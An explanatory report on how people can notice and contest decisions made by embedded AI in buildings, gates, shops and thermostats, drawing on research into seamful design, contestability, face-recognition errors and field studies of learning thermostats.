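# Noticing and contesting AI decisions in buildings, transport and cities

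## What it means for an AI decision to have no interface

Embedded AI is software that senses, infers and acts from inside a building, vehicle, street or gate, without a screen that the affected person uses. Such software adjusts heating, finds parked cars whose drivers have not paid, compares shoppers' faces with lists of suspected thieves, and opens border gates or keeps them shut. The decision subject is the person a decision affects, who may never have chosen to use the system and often does not know it is there. The operator is the organisation, such as a city, shop or border force, that runs the system and acts on its output. It is usually separate from the supplier that built the software, which matters when someone wants to complain.

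Someone is reading alone in a meeting room when, after ten minutes, the lights go out. The motion sensor detected no movement, the controller treated that as an empty room, and a relay cut the power. The reader waves an arm and the lights come back on. The error is trivial, mostly because the reader notices it at once and can fix it by waving. If the controller also logged the room as unused, the reader would not know, and waving would not correct the log.

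### From sensor to action

The meeting room already has the whole chain of sensing, inference and action. *Intelligibility and Accountability*, a 2001 essay by Bellotti and Edwards on systems that respond to their surroundings, separates what a device can sense (carbon dioxide, light, speech, movement) from what it can only infer (identity, role, relationship, intent). In the essay's heating example, a device can measure the temperature of a room but cannot tell when the room is too hot, because that depends on who is in it and whether they have just come back from a jog.

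The meeting room system uses a programmer's rule that ten minutes without movement means the room is empty, with no machine learning. In a newer building, a camera might replace the motion sensor, and a model trained on many example images would estimate the probability that somebody is present. The system would usually then apply a fixed rule to leave the lights on if that probability is above a certain level.

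Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this kind of decision as a formula that gives 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. In the formula, x̃ is the data the operator holds about the person, p̂ is the model's estimate, and τ is the threshold. Each of these can be wrong separately. The data can be false because of a dirty lens or a record that belongs to someone else, and the model can be inaccurate. Setting the threshold means choosing how many wrong decisions to accept, which Freiesleben and colleagues call an ethical decision.

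Bellotti and Edwards also objected to the common engineering practice of building the sensing and inference components separately from the application that acts on their output. The application then receives only a conclusion, so it can't explain how the system reached it. Staff can end up in the same position. A guard who receives an alert about a possible match or violation may know little more than the alert itself.

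### Thresholds and three kinds of error

Face recognition software compares two images and computes a similarity score. The threshold is the score above which the system declares a match. Three things can go wrong:

- A false match: the system takes one person for another.
- A false non-match: the system fails to recognise the right person.
- A failure to acquire: the system cannot capture a usable face or fingerprint, so no comparison takes place.

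Suppose a system compares 1,000 pairs of images showing different people and 1,000 pairs showing the same person. These invented numbers illustrate a general pattern.

| Threshold | False matches in 1,000 different-person comparisons | False non-matches in 1,000 same-person comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 100 |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 removes 49 false matches and adds 95 false non-matches. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some pairs of strangers score higher than some pairs of pictures of the same person. Better images or a better model can shrink that overlap, but changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. If the camera gets no usable image of another 15 people, they have no score and need another way to get through or be served.

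Which error harms people depends on how the system is used. At a passport gate, a false non-match stops the rightful traveller, who notices immediately because the gate stays shut. In a shop, the system searches a watchlist, a stored set of faces or identities, and a false match harms an innocent customer, who may notice only a guard walking behind them.

Checking a face against a longer watchlist also raises the chance of a false match. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a shopper checked against 500 faces would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of being falsely matched to somebody, if the comparisons were independent. An operator therefore needs a far stricter threshold than any in the table, but the system then misses more of the people on the list.

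### Weiser's invisible tool

The best-known advocate of making computers disappear was Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. "The most profound technologies are those that disappear," Weiser (1991) wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, and he expected hundreds of computers in every room. He compared them to electric motors. A factory around 1900 had a single engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys, while an ordinary car of 1991 had twenty-two motors that the driver did not think about. Weiser thought this kind of computing needed little AI. In PARC's experimental offices, for example, a door opened only to the right badge wearer, which takes little more than a badge reader and a list.

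In *The World is not a Desktop*, Weiser (1993) called a good tool invisible, meaning only that it does not intrude on the user's consciousness. People wearing glasses look at the world, not at the glasses, and a blind man tapping a cane feels the street. In both examples, the user picked up the tool for a purpose of their own. A shopper whose face a camera compares with a watchlist is not using the system. It does not intrude on the shop's task, as Weiser wanted, but it is also hidden from the person it acts on, and his argument gives no reason to want that.

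Weiser saw part of the danger in 1991, when he warned that networked sensors in every room could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy". He also liked a rule from Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University that computers should have the same privacy safeguards as the physical world, where a burglar can break a lock but leaves evidence of it. In a 1994 talk, *Building Invisible Interfaces*, Weiser called "seamless" a misleading goal and asked for "beautiful seams". Companies and research programmes took up seamlessness anyway, as Chalmers and MacColl later complained in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*. Their alternative, seamful design, means choosing which of a system's gaps and uncertainties to show people.

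### What the screen used to supply

In *Making Sense of Sensing Systems*, a 2002 conference paper, Bellotti, Back and colleagues asked how a user addresses a system, knows that it is detecting their input, specifies what it should act on, checks that it did the right thing and recovers from mistakes. Designers of desktop software can use standard features for these purposes, such as a flashing cursor, a menu, a visible result and buttons for cancel and undo. Online services usually add the company's name at the top of the page, an error message that gives some reason, and a confirmation email that serves as a receipt. A system of sensors has none of these features unless somebody builds them in.

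Two research systems that Bellotti and colleagues discuss show how much a designer's choices affect whether people can tell they are being observed. Conference Assistant tracked people at a conference through a device they carried and told other attendees where they were and when they had arrived at or left a session. It gave no sign that it was doing so. EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Europe, had cameras in its public areas. The sensing was no less intrusive, but passers-by could tell they were on camera because they could see themselves on monitors next to the cameras.

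Bellotti and Edwards make a similar point with the example of a thermostat that is in an unknown location, has no display of the temperature setting, and controls the heating in a house whose occupant does not know it exists. The heating might work perfectly well technically, but the occupant could neither adjust it nor work out that it had broken.

All these questions still assume a user who wants something from the system. Many people subject to a decision first need to know whether there is a system at all. *Invisible but Understandable* (Diefenbach, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical visitor in a smart living room who mentions having to leave in a minute, and the room hands over their coat. The visitor may be impressed but also upset, because they had no idea anything was listening. They needed to know about the microphone before hearing how the room reached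 its conclusion, which is the explanation the resident might want.

### Five steps to a successful challenge

To get a decision of this sort reversed and keep it from recurring, a person has to:

1. notice that a decision took place;
2. find out who is responsible for it;
3. get the reasons and the evidence behind it;
4. reach someone with the power to change it;
5. have the record and the system corrected.

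The early steps follow an old finding in the sociology of law. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, described how an injury turns into a dispute through "naming" (seeing that something harmful happened), "blaming" (holding somebody responsible) and "claiming" (asking that person for a remedy). It becomes a dispute if the other side refuses. Few injuries get that far, and most stop at an early stage. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a recognised disease and a basis for compensation only when they began to see this as a problem.

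Each step generally depends on the one before it, so the losses multiply. If one in ten of the people affected by 1,000 wrong decisions notices, and half of those remaining get through each later step, about six decisions are corrected. If the operator set up a perfect appeals desk, so that everyone who reached step four got through it, the number would rise to about twelve. If instead everyone noticed and the later steps stayed the same, it would be about sixty. These figures are made up, but they illustrate a concern of Felstiner and colleagues that help offered late in a dispute mostly benefits people who have already got over the early hurdles. They also show why a low number of complaints is weak evidence of a low number of errors.

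Operators sometimes provide several of the things people need to notice and contest a decision at once. For example, someone fined by post receives notice of the decision, the name of the authority and normally an address for objections. When a camera flags someone to a guard, the alert doesn't give that person any of this information.

There is evidence of failure at most of the steps, though much of it comes from decisions on paper or online. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite findings by the AI Now Institute that US states using automated decisions had failed to tell people that a decision existed, explained it inadequately, or left out how to appeal. They also describe a survey of 519 social media users by Sarah Myers West. Many of the 230 who appealed against moderation decisions had trouble with the process, and complaints included missing instructions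 and unanswered appeals. In Britain, Mia Leslie reports research by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, which found that routes to redress for automated decisions work badly, largely for lack of transparency. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) also counts it as a failure when an appeal forum exists but has unrealistic standards or no remedies.

### Oversight, override and appeal

A system is contestable if people can dispute its decisions and the operator must respond. Scholars disagree about how much the term should cover. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's draft AI ethics principles and found agreement that contestability protects individuals, but little agreement on what it is. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, prefer a narrow sense: giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision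 be revoked. That definition suits a loan refusal but leaves out too much for a camera in a shop, because even good information is of little use if nobody has to respond to the demand.

The common reassurance that "a human is in the loop" can refer to quite different arrangements. Oversight is supervision by the operator, whose staff watch the system, check alerts and can switch it off. The decision subject has no part in it and may never hear of it. An override is an immediate change to what the system does, made by the affected person or by staff on the spot, like the arm waved in the meeting room. An appeal is a later request for the operator or an outside body to reconsider. Human review is a check of the system's output by a person. It can happen before the output takes effect, as part of oversight, or later, as part of an appeal.

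Overrides and appeals do not substitute for one another. An override is fast, but it may leave the record unchanged. If a guard lets a customer in after a false match and nobody corrects the watchlist, the customer faces the same alert on the next visit. An appeal can correct the record, but it comes too late for someone who has missed a flight. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) draws related distinctions for job applicants: an appeal has a person review the decision again, an opt-out provides a human from the start, and a bias audit examines the system without reopening individual cases.

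Some complaints concern more than one person's case. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes four levels of challenge for AI in public space. Residents could ask for inaccurate public information to be corrected, or contest a particular output. They could also contest a use that has expanded beyond its original purpose and request a pause, or trigger a review that might end in the system's removal. The last two matter for the fifth step, because an operator can correct one record after another without fixing the cause. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests, among other things, that operators state publicly how appeals have changed their policies.

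### Why an explanation is not yet a challenge

Much technical work on helping people respond to AI decisions has focused on explanations. A popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Researchers call this kind of help recourse. It is useful to someone who plans to apply again, but it assumes the refusal was right, so it does little for a person whose salary the bank recorded wrongly.

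Freiesleben and colleagues show that counterfactuals and other standard explanations, even combined with common sense about how a model ought to behave, can establish only that the model errs somewhere among similar cases, which is not enough to overturn a particular decision. Better grounds are proof that the operator's data about the person are wrong, relevant facts that the system never took into account, and disagreement among equally good models. A member of the public could hardly obtain evidence of such disagreement without the operator's help.

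An explanation can sometimes provide enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, which Huang and Grote distinguish from enough evidence to overturn it. For example, if a rejected job applicant learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, the decision should be reviewed. But their analysis assumes that the decision is fully automated. They note that where a human has the final say, the person affected also needs to know what that human did with the system's output. A guard who acts on an alert is an example of this harder case.

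Even a good explanation does not oblige anyone to act on it. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) observe that the usual requirements for explainable AI do not include correcting the faults that an explanation exposes. They would add grounds for the objection, a way for the two sides to interact, and the ability to correct faults. They also accept that a person can dispute an outcome without an explanation. A shopper wrongly stopped by a guard as a known thief can object without knowing how the software compares faces. The shopper may even be carrying a driving licence that proves the mistake, but only someone with access to the watchlist can remove the entry.

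## Seamful design and its extension to AI

A guard whose phone shows "match", with no sign of how uncertain the match is, has little reason to doubt it. Designers of sensing systems faced a milder version of this problem in the early 2000s, when they had to decide how much of a sensor's unreliability to show. They use the word *seam* for a place where a system's assumptions do not fit the real world, such as a gap in sensor coverage or an uncertain match.

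In 2003 Chalmers and MacColl, two computer scientists at the University of Glasgow, questioned whether designers should aim for seamlessness by default. One of their examples was the mobile phone, which displays signal strength as bars so that a person with a weak signal can move somewhere better. It normally hides the handover from one transmitter's area to the next, which few people want to know about. Some phones could display the current area for owners who asked for it.

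### The museum visitor who jumped

The Glasgow group had built a system that let three people visit an exhibition about the architect Charles Rennie Mackintosh together. One walked around the room with a handheld computer, another moved a figure through a 3D model of the room, and the third read web pages and clicked on a flat map. They talked over a shared audio channel and could see one another's positions.

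The software had exact data on where the two remote visitors had moved or clicked, but it had to estimate the position of the person in the room. The handheld picked up ultrasonic signals, which the designers bounced off the ceiling to improve coverage and keep the equipment out of sight. A partial wall split the space, some displays had roofs, and many surfaces reflected sound. In tests, half of the estimates were within 0.52 metres of the true position and 95% within 1.83 metres. In a small exhibition, an error of that size can make the software show someone in front of the wrong object.

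The displays nevertheless showed the handheld visitor at a precise point, like the other two. The remote visitors saw this person jump by up to two metres, and it was sometimes hard to tell what everyone was looking at. Chalmers and MacColl blamed their own design, which they called "excessively seamless". They thought it might have been more useful to show the area the visitor was probably in.

Better sensors would not have fixed everything. The web visitor could follow a link from a painting to its past owners without moving on the map, and a page about how a painter's style developed does not belong to any one spot in the room.

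The trials lasted only an hour on average, but people found ways to cope. One visitor in the 3D model made their figure run back and forth so that the others could spot it on their small maps. At a long timeline of the artist's life, the displayed positions were too coarse to single out a panel, so visitors said the year aloud and repeated it far more than people in an ordinary museum would. These tricks relied on companions who were listening and wanted to help, which someone in front of a closed gate may not have.

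MacColl, Chalmers and colleagues, in *Seamful ubiquity*, an earlier workshop paper, had listed four policies for presenting uncertain information, which they credited to their colleague Steve Benford:

- Pessimistic: show only what is known to be correct.
- Optimistic: show everything as if it were correct.
- Cautious: show the uncertainty.
- Opportunistic: exploit the uncertainty.

The museum displays were optimistic, meaning that they left out the uncertainty, and a guard's alert that leaves it out is optimistic too. The Glasgow group started work on cautious displays, which show the uncertainty, including maps of signal strength and positioning accuracy.

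### Runners who learned where the signal failed

People can also exploit a seam that nobody designed. In *Can You See Me Now?*, a game played in Sheffield over two days in 2001, three performers ran through the streets with handheld computers and satellite positioning, chasing members of the public who moved around an online map of the city. The estimated positioning error averaged 12.4 metres and reached 106 metres, and was worse in narrow streets than in open spaces.

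On the first day the runners struggled to catch many players. By the second day they had learned where satellite coverage was poor, and they waited for players to enter open areas where a runner's position updated quickly. One runner agreed with an interviewer that this was an ambush. The online players did not account for the inaccuracy in positioning when they moved.

Chalmers and MacColl present this as an example of users adapting a technology to their own purposes. But the runners had two days to learn the system's weaknesses, while the 214 players survived for between 13 seconds and 50 minutes. Guards have a similar advantage over shoppers because they work with their system every day. Operators therefore can't expect the people affected by a system to discover its weaknesses by using it.

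Chalmers and MacColl did not claim that showing seams is always good. They thought that in legal, medical or educational settings, for example, consistent behaviour might matter more than letting users adapt a system.

### What Bellotti and Edwards demanded

Chalmers and MacColl largely left the question of which parts of a system people need to see to field studies. Bellotti and Edwards had already set two more specific requirements for context-aware systems in their 2001 essay. The first, intelligibility, means that a system must be able to show users what information it has, how it got it and what it is doing with it. The second, accountability, had a narrower meaning than is usual today. When a system connects people, its users must be visible to one another and answerable for what they do.

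They turned these requirements into four demands:

1. Inform users of what the system can do and how it currently interprets the situation.
2. Give feedback before and after an action, so that users know what will happen and what they have done.
3. Disclose who is acting, and what they are doing, particularly when they have access to information that is not public.
4. Give users control over actions that affect them, especially where interests conflict.

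Designers could set one of these aside, but only as an explicit decision that it was unnecessary or cost too much.

Users should be able to find out whether and how the system captured their personal information, what happens to it inside the system, who has access to it, and for what purpose. One of the two authors took part in the evaluation of PEPYS, a system at EuroPARC that recorded people's activities and often interpreted them wrongly. She discovered that it had tracked her movements before she volunteered to use it.

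To keep users in control, Bellotti and Edwards proposed that what a system does should depend on how much doubt there is about what the user wants. If there is only slight doubt, the system may act, provided that the user can easily correct it. If the doubt is significant, it should ask for confirmation first. If there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. They thought Microsoft Word's automatic corrections were so infuriating because Word neither asked for confirmation nor offered a choice, and because its mistakes were hard to stop or undo.

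That rule needs some adjustment for a gate or a shop entrance. The person clearly wants to get in, but their identity is uncertain, and they may have a reason to lie if asked to confirm the system's guess.

### Why seamless design is not the enemy

Inman and Ribes (2019) reviewed the literature on seamful and seamless design and treated the two as complements rather than rivals. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) summarise in *PatchLens*, the two are complementary because no system reveals everything, so the designer always has to choose which boundaries to show and which to hide. For example, if a phone displayed an alert for every handover between cells, its signal bars would be harder to notice.

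Inman and Ribes found the same idea in Weiser, the original advocate of invisible computing. They write that he called for "strategic revelation of complexity, error, or backgrounded tasks" (quoted in Hengesbach, 2022). The word "strategic" is important because if hiding something is a design decision, both the designer and the operator who buys the system should be able to give a reason for it.

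### Seamful XAI in three steps

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) turned this general advice into a procedure for explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable. It defines a seam as a mismatch between the assumptions developers made when building an AI system and the conditions in which people use it.

Their example is a bank's software that rejects a loan application from Ahmed, a very good customer. Nadia, the loan officer, checks the software's explanation, which lists the factors behind the rejection, and finds nothing wrong. But the software still applies a rule from 2020 that limits applicants to three active loans. New regulations raised the limit to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. An accurate account of the software's calculation does not show Nadia that the software lags behind the regulations. If she knew, she could start a manual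 review.

**Anticipate breakdowns.** The team starts by asking what could go wrong for different users in different circumstances, and tries not to picture only an ideal user for whom everything goes to plan.

**Locate the seams.** For each breakdown, the team asks what they could do to *make* it happen. Ehsan and colleagues adapted this question from a method engineers use in high-stakes fields such as nuclear power. The team then looks for causes at six stages: data collection, training, testing, the data fed into the deployed system, the use of its output, and updates. They describe each seam by stating what was expected and how reality differs.

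The team puts a seam on a "Reflection Card", which users can see, only if it helps them act on the AI's recommendation in an informed way (actionability), justify rejecting it (contestability), or adapt its output to a purpose the designers did not plan for (appropriation). The team can conceal the other seams. Ehsan and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise after launch, perhaps every quarter, because nobody will foresee every problem.

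Forty-three people tried out the procedure, including AI researchers, designers, data scientists, product managers and five loan officers. Each worked through the loan scenario on an online whiteboard, in a session that lasted 65 minutes on average, then applied the idea to a product from their own field. Only one knew anything about seamful design beforehand. Together they came up with 85 seams and chose to reveal 47, of which 35 arose after launch, in the data fed to the system, in its updates or in the use of its output. One loan officer pointed out, for example, that reports from different credit bureaus may conflict.

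Participants liked the procedure. Several said asking how to cause a failure kept them from jumping straight to solutions and let them think freely about bad outcomes. Others said having to justify each seam on the card prevented "seam bloat", in which designers overwhelm users with seams. Participants also foresaw a conflict between teams, because a product team trying to reach the market may not want to reveal the same seams as an AI ethics team. Some wanted to know how much each seam affected the AI's decisions, which the card did not show.

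The study suggests that people with relevant experience can quickly learn the procedure and use it to find plausible seams, at least when researchers give them sample breakdowns and seams. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings formative and leave the effects on users to later work. Nobody used a Reflection Card to decide a real loan application, so the study can't show whether revealing seams leads to better decisions or only to more hesitation.

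The "user" throughout was also the loan officer. Ahmed, the decision subject in this report's terms, is a character in the scenario. The card was not written for him, and he gets his review only if Nadia notices the mismatch and acts on it.

### Later uses of the idea

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that seams matter more with large language models, because users can't see inside a commercial chatbot and would learn little of use if they could. They compare seamful design to a map of a home's Wi-Fi dead zones, which helps the occupants without explaining how a router works. *A Systematic Literature Review of Infrastructure Studies in SIGCHI* (2025) includes Inman and Ribes's review among earlier surveys of infrastructure research, a field centrally concerned with the social side of technical systems.

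A chatbot's reply looks like one finished piece of text, although the model produces it a fragment at a time. Lincroft and colleagues' browser tool, PatchLens, shows which word fragment each layer of a model is closest to predicting. Users can also drag one layer's state into another run to see whether the output changes. In a study of 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 who used PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used an established teaching tool. PatchLens users also reported less mental effort, but the comparison of how much the two groups learned was inconclusive. A well-made display can apparently make a complicated mechanism less tiring to explore, but the participants had volunteered for a study about learning and were not dealing with an AI system during an everyday journey.

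### A door that recognises faces

In a hypothetical block of flats, the front door opens when a camera recognises a tenant, and the landlord is the system's operator. The system might keep the door shut for a tenant, open it for a stranger, or record the wrong person as having come home. For the first failure, the designers ask how they would deliberately lock a tenant out.

| Stage | Expectation | Reality |
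|---|---|---|
| Data collection | One photo of each tenant is enough | Some photos are five years old |
| Training | The training images resemble the tenants | They include few people over 80 |
| Testing | Results at midday hold all day | Low winter sun shines into the camera |
| Input | Every face appears at camera height | A wheelchair user's face is below the picture |
| Use of output | Staff help anyone the door refuses | Nobody is on duty after six |
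| Updates | The list of tenants is current | The landlord updates it on Mondays, and someone moved in on Friday |

A person outside sees the same closed door in all of these cases, but each needs a different remedy. The camera never got a usable image of the wheelchair user, which is called a failure to acquire. The old photo and the low sun may cause a false non-match. For the tenant who moved in on Friday, the face recognition worked correctly but the list was wrong, so a more accurate model would not help.

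The designers now have to choose what to reveal, and to whom. A tenant at the closed door needs to know whether the camera failed to get a clear image or found no match, because moving might solve the first problem but not the second. A "no match" message should also show tenants and staff the date of the last update, which gives the new tenant grounds to object. Knowing about the shortage of older faces in the training images won't help someone who is locked out, but a tenants' association could use it to demand a test, so it should be in a published document. Before visitors come within range of the camera, they need a notice with the landlord's name and another way to get in.

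Some details should stay hidden. If the display showed the exact similarity score, an intruder could try one photograph after another and watch the score rise. If it named the tenant whom a visitor most resembled, it would reveal who lives there.

Bellotti and Edwards's rule about doubt also helps here if it is applied to doubt about identity. A score just below the threshold could prompt a request for a key card, and a missing image could prompt the system to offer a choice of card, code or bell. The Seamful XAI procedure does not guarantee these fallbacks. It tests whether information would justify saying no to the AI, which is enough for Nadia because she can start a review herself. The new tenant may have very good grounds to object at eight in the evening and still be locked out, because nobody is there to answer the bell.

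### The burden on people who only want to pass

The main objection to seamful design is that most people at a door want to go through it, not study the system's weaknesses. Ehsan and colleagues cite supporting research in which technical explanations burdened people who lacked the ability or motivation to engage with them. Drivers in an Amsterdam project, described later, also found transparency burdensome.

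The usual reply is that seamful design is selective. Participants left 38 seams off their cards, which shows that people can be selective in practice. Timing also helps. If the hypothetical door handles 1,000 arrivals a day and wrongly refuses 20, an explanation that appears only after a refusal takes no time or attention from the other 980 people. The 20 have already had to stop and have a reason to read it.

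This reply works well for errors that people notice, but much less well for silent ones. When the door mistakes a stranger for a tenant, the stranger walks in and the tenant, who is elsewhere, gets a false entry in the log. The door has refused no one, so nothing triggers an explanation. The tenant would need access to the log, or a message whenever the door records an entry in their name. A shop camera that compares every customer with a watchlist is an even harder case, because the shop has no contact details for most customers. It must either put up a notice for everyone, though most people will never have a problem, or leave some people unaware that the camera compared them with the list.

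Choosing which seams to show also gives power to whoever makes the choice. The landlord in the example has good reasons to hide similarity scores, but also a bad reason to hide that nobody is on duty after six, since disclosing this would invite complaints and fixing it would cost money. The Seamful XAI procedure allows an extra round of ranking by business goals, so the staffing gap could easily be left off the card. Ehsan and colleagues say that end users can join the sessions where a team finds and filters seams. For the door, that would mean inviting tenants, including the one in the wheelchair, before the landlord decides what the display will show.

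## Thermostats that learn and thermostats controlled from outside the home

AI decisions should be easier to notice and contest with a thermostat than at the front door of a block of flats, because the people affected live with the thermostat, one of them usually chose it, and they may feel cold when it gets something wrong. But its display mostly shows a temperature, and the occupants seldom check what it will do at six the next morning or whether it has detected that anybody is at home.

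Much of the early field evidence concerns the Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had bought one, and ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks. Later models may behave differently.

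### How a one-off change becomes a habit

For about a week, the first Nest thermostat recorded the temperature changes people made on the wall unit, a phone or the website. It built a schedule from these changes and kept adjusting it as people made more. If the motion sensor in the wall unit detected no movement for about two hours, the thermostat switched to an "away" temperature to save energy. The manufacturer did not publish the details of the algorithm.

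*Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) describes an owner who set the temperature to 75°F at 4:30 on a Wednesday and later found the same setting on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. This helps if the owner wants 75°F every afternoon, but the thermostat receives only the new temperature, not the reason for it. Another man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat, and his Nest thermostat made the change part of his routine. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told Yang and Newman, six months after saying it worked well.

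The Nest's method is secret, but McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, published the formula behind Squid, a heating system they built for research. Squid learned how warm people wanted a room at different energy prices. It started from this rule:

temperature = 22 − 0.245 × price

The temperature is in °C and the price in pence per kilowatt-hour, so at 20p Squid would aim for 17.1°C. Suppose someone with flu sets it to 21°C. Squid then revises its prediction for that price:

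new prediction = old prediction + k × (chosen temperature − old prediction)

Here k = v / (v + n), where v measures how uncertain the system's prediction is and n allows for random variation in people's choices. With Squid's starting values, v is 3.8 and n is about 3.0, so k is about 0.56. The next time energy costs 20p, Squid sets its target to 19.3°C, so one evening of flu has moved the target more than halfway to the sick person's setting. A smaller k would reduce the effect of exceptions but make the system slower to learn real preferences.

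An override in these systems therefore changes the current setting and also affects later ones, but people tend to think only of the immediate change. Squid kept a manual setting for a limited period, then returned to its own updated prediction. Its button read "Save", whereas an earlier research system had labelled the button "Save & Learn". One user admitted that when he made a change, he did not register that it would also apply later.

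Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark a change as an exception that the system should not learn from, but they recognized that people may not know at the time whether it is exceptional.

### Noticing by being too hot

One diarist was working at home when the room became uncomfortably warm. The thermostat had gone into away mode, and the house had reached about 80°F. He set it back to 73°F and turned the away feature off, but for the next six hours he walked past the thermostat every hour to make sure it detected him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house. He still left the feature off because he expected it to fail again.

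He noticed the first error because he was hot, but cooling an empty house is harder to notice because nobody is there to feel it. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy at some point because away mode failed to start. One woman found out only after several days, during the hottest week.

Owners also had trouble working out what the thermostat was doing. They wondered whether it ever finished learning, how much data it needed, and what happened when several people changed the temperature. One wrote that the instructions "basically ask for trust, (perhaps before trust is earned)". Another deleted the temporary changes from his schedule, found that the Nest had stopped learning, and thought it was probably his fault, which makes a complaint to the manufacturer unlikely.

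Some participants worked around problems with the Nest's learning by tidying up the schedule by hand or checking the record of when the heating and cooling had run. One erased everything and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had regular routines. Eight said the learning did not work well. Most participants were still happy with the product, largely because it was much easier to control than their old thermostat.

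These owners were also unusually keen. They tended to be affluent and technically skilled, and 18 of the 19 main users were men. If they couldn't work out how the thermostat learned, less interested people probably couldn't either.

### A year later

Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people from nine of the households again in 2013, when they had owned a Nest for 12 to 21 months. Only two said they were still paying attention to the thermostat to save energy. Many could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule.

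When the researchers asked people to look at their thermostats' settings, people in four of the nine households were surprised. One man's schedule let the house warm up to 85°F on an ordinary working day, but his away temperature was 80°F. When he pressed "Away" before leaving for the weekend, he set the system to cool the empty house more than it did on a working day. A couple who thought both their thermostats were adjusting themselves found that one had no schedule. Another owner said he trusted his because "it's fancy and it lights up when you put your hand near it".

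The Nest had faded into the background, much as Weiser hoped computers would. Yang and colleagues thought these owners would not have noticed the problems without the interviews.

### Suggesting a schedule instead

*How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes ThermoCoach, a system that recommended thermostat schedules instead of setting them itself. It used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to estimate how likely a home was to be occupied at each time of day, then emailed the household its current schedule and three alternatives. Each alternative came with a forecast saving (5%, 7% or 10%) and a comfort forecast that ranged from "Barely change" to "Will decrease". Occupants could activate an alternative with a click, edit it first, or keep their current schedule.

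The researchers tested ThermoCoach in a 12-week field trial in 2014 and interviewed 36 households, all with newly installed Nests. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, another used the Nest's automatic features, and a third programmed by hand but also received ThermoCoach's suggestions. The third group saved 4.7% more energy than the manual group and 12.4% more than the automatic group. Eight of its 13 homes adopted a new schedule based on the suggestions. Six of those eight previously had no energy-saving settings for times when the residents were out.

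The result is encouraging for suggestions, but it doesn't show that asking people saved the energy. ThermoCoach planned around when people were at home, while the Nest built its schedule from the changes people made to the temperature, often for comfort. An automatic system with ThermoCoach's data might have done just as well. The groups were also small, and 25 of the 36 households included someone with a master's degree or a PhD.

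A suggestion suits someone who wants to contest a decision because it arrives before anything changes, shows the alternatives, and does no harm if it is wrong and nobody accepts it. But it needs attention, which the Nest owners had largely stopped giving after a year. An occasional email about the schedule seems reasonable, but asking permission every half hour, whenever the energy price changes, would be too disruptive.

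### Could people tell when the heating was wrong?

Squid did make changes that often. McAreavey and colleagues installed it on one radiator in each of ten English homes for seven weeks in early 2023, with 18 participants. Its model was very simple for machine learning, and the web app showed it through a line graph of temperature against price, a gauge of the user's sensitivity to price, four more detailed charts, and a written log of changes.

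During the last four weeks, the researchers tampered with each household's system six times by feeding it false information about the occupants' choices or energy prices. The participants knew this would happen. They had half an hour of training and could earn a £10 voucher for each incident they diagnosed.

Even so, participants missed some of the tampering. Everyone said it was easiest to detect when the log showed changes they had not made. False prices were much harder to detect, and several people missed every instance. One participant noticed an odd temperature but dismissed it because nothing else looked wrong. Another took a gauge needle in the red as proof of tampering, although a person's own choices could put it there.

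The log was one of the least-used features in the first three weeks, but it later became the main diagnostic tool. People could read down the list and ask themselves whether they had done each thing. The detailed charts were the least-used feature throughout. The shaded areas that represented the model's uncertainty especially confused participants, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to help people by displaying uncertainty.

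McAreavey and colleagues did find some benefits from showing participants the model. One woman saw a target of 15°C and suspected tampering, until she checked the price line and realised that the system should choose 15°C at about 30p. She and another participant also used their understanding of the model to work out that someone had falsified the prices. Seeing the model let them tell a strange but correct decision from a wrong one, which they could not have done from a log of temperatures alone.

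Recovery was less satisfactory because the main remedy, resetting the affected part of the model, also erased what it had learned. One man stopped teaching the model because he expected another attack to force another reset. People in an ordinary home, who have not been warned or trained, would probably take longer to notice tampering.

### The day Xcel locked the thermostats

Unlike these people, about 22,000 customers of the utility Xcel Energy in Colorado could not turn their heating or cooling up or down on a Tuesday in August 2022. Denver7 reported in *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* that Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home when it was about 90°F outside. The thermostat displayed a message that the temperature was locked because of an "energy emergency". The temperature stayed at 78 or 79°F for hours,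 and some other customers reported 88°F indoors.

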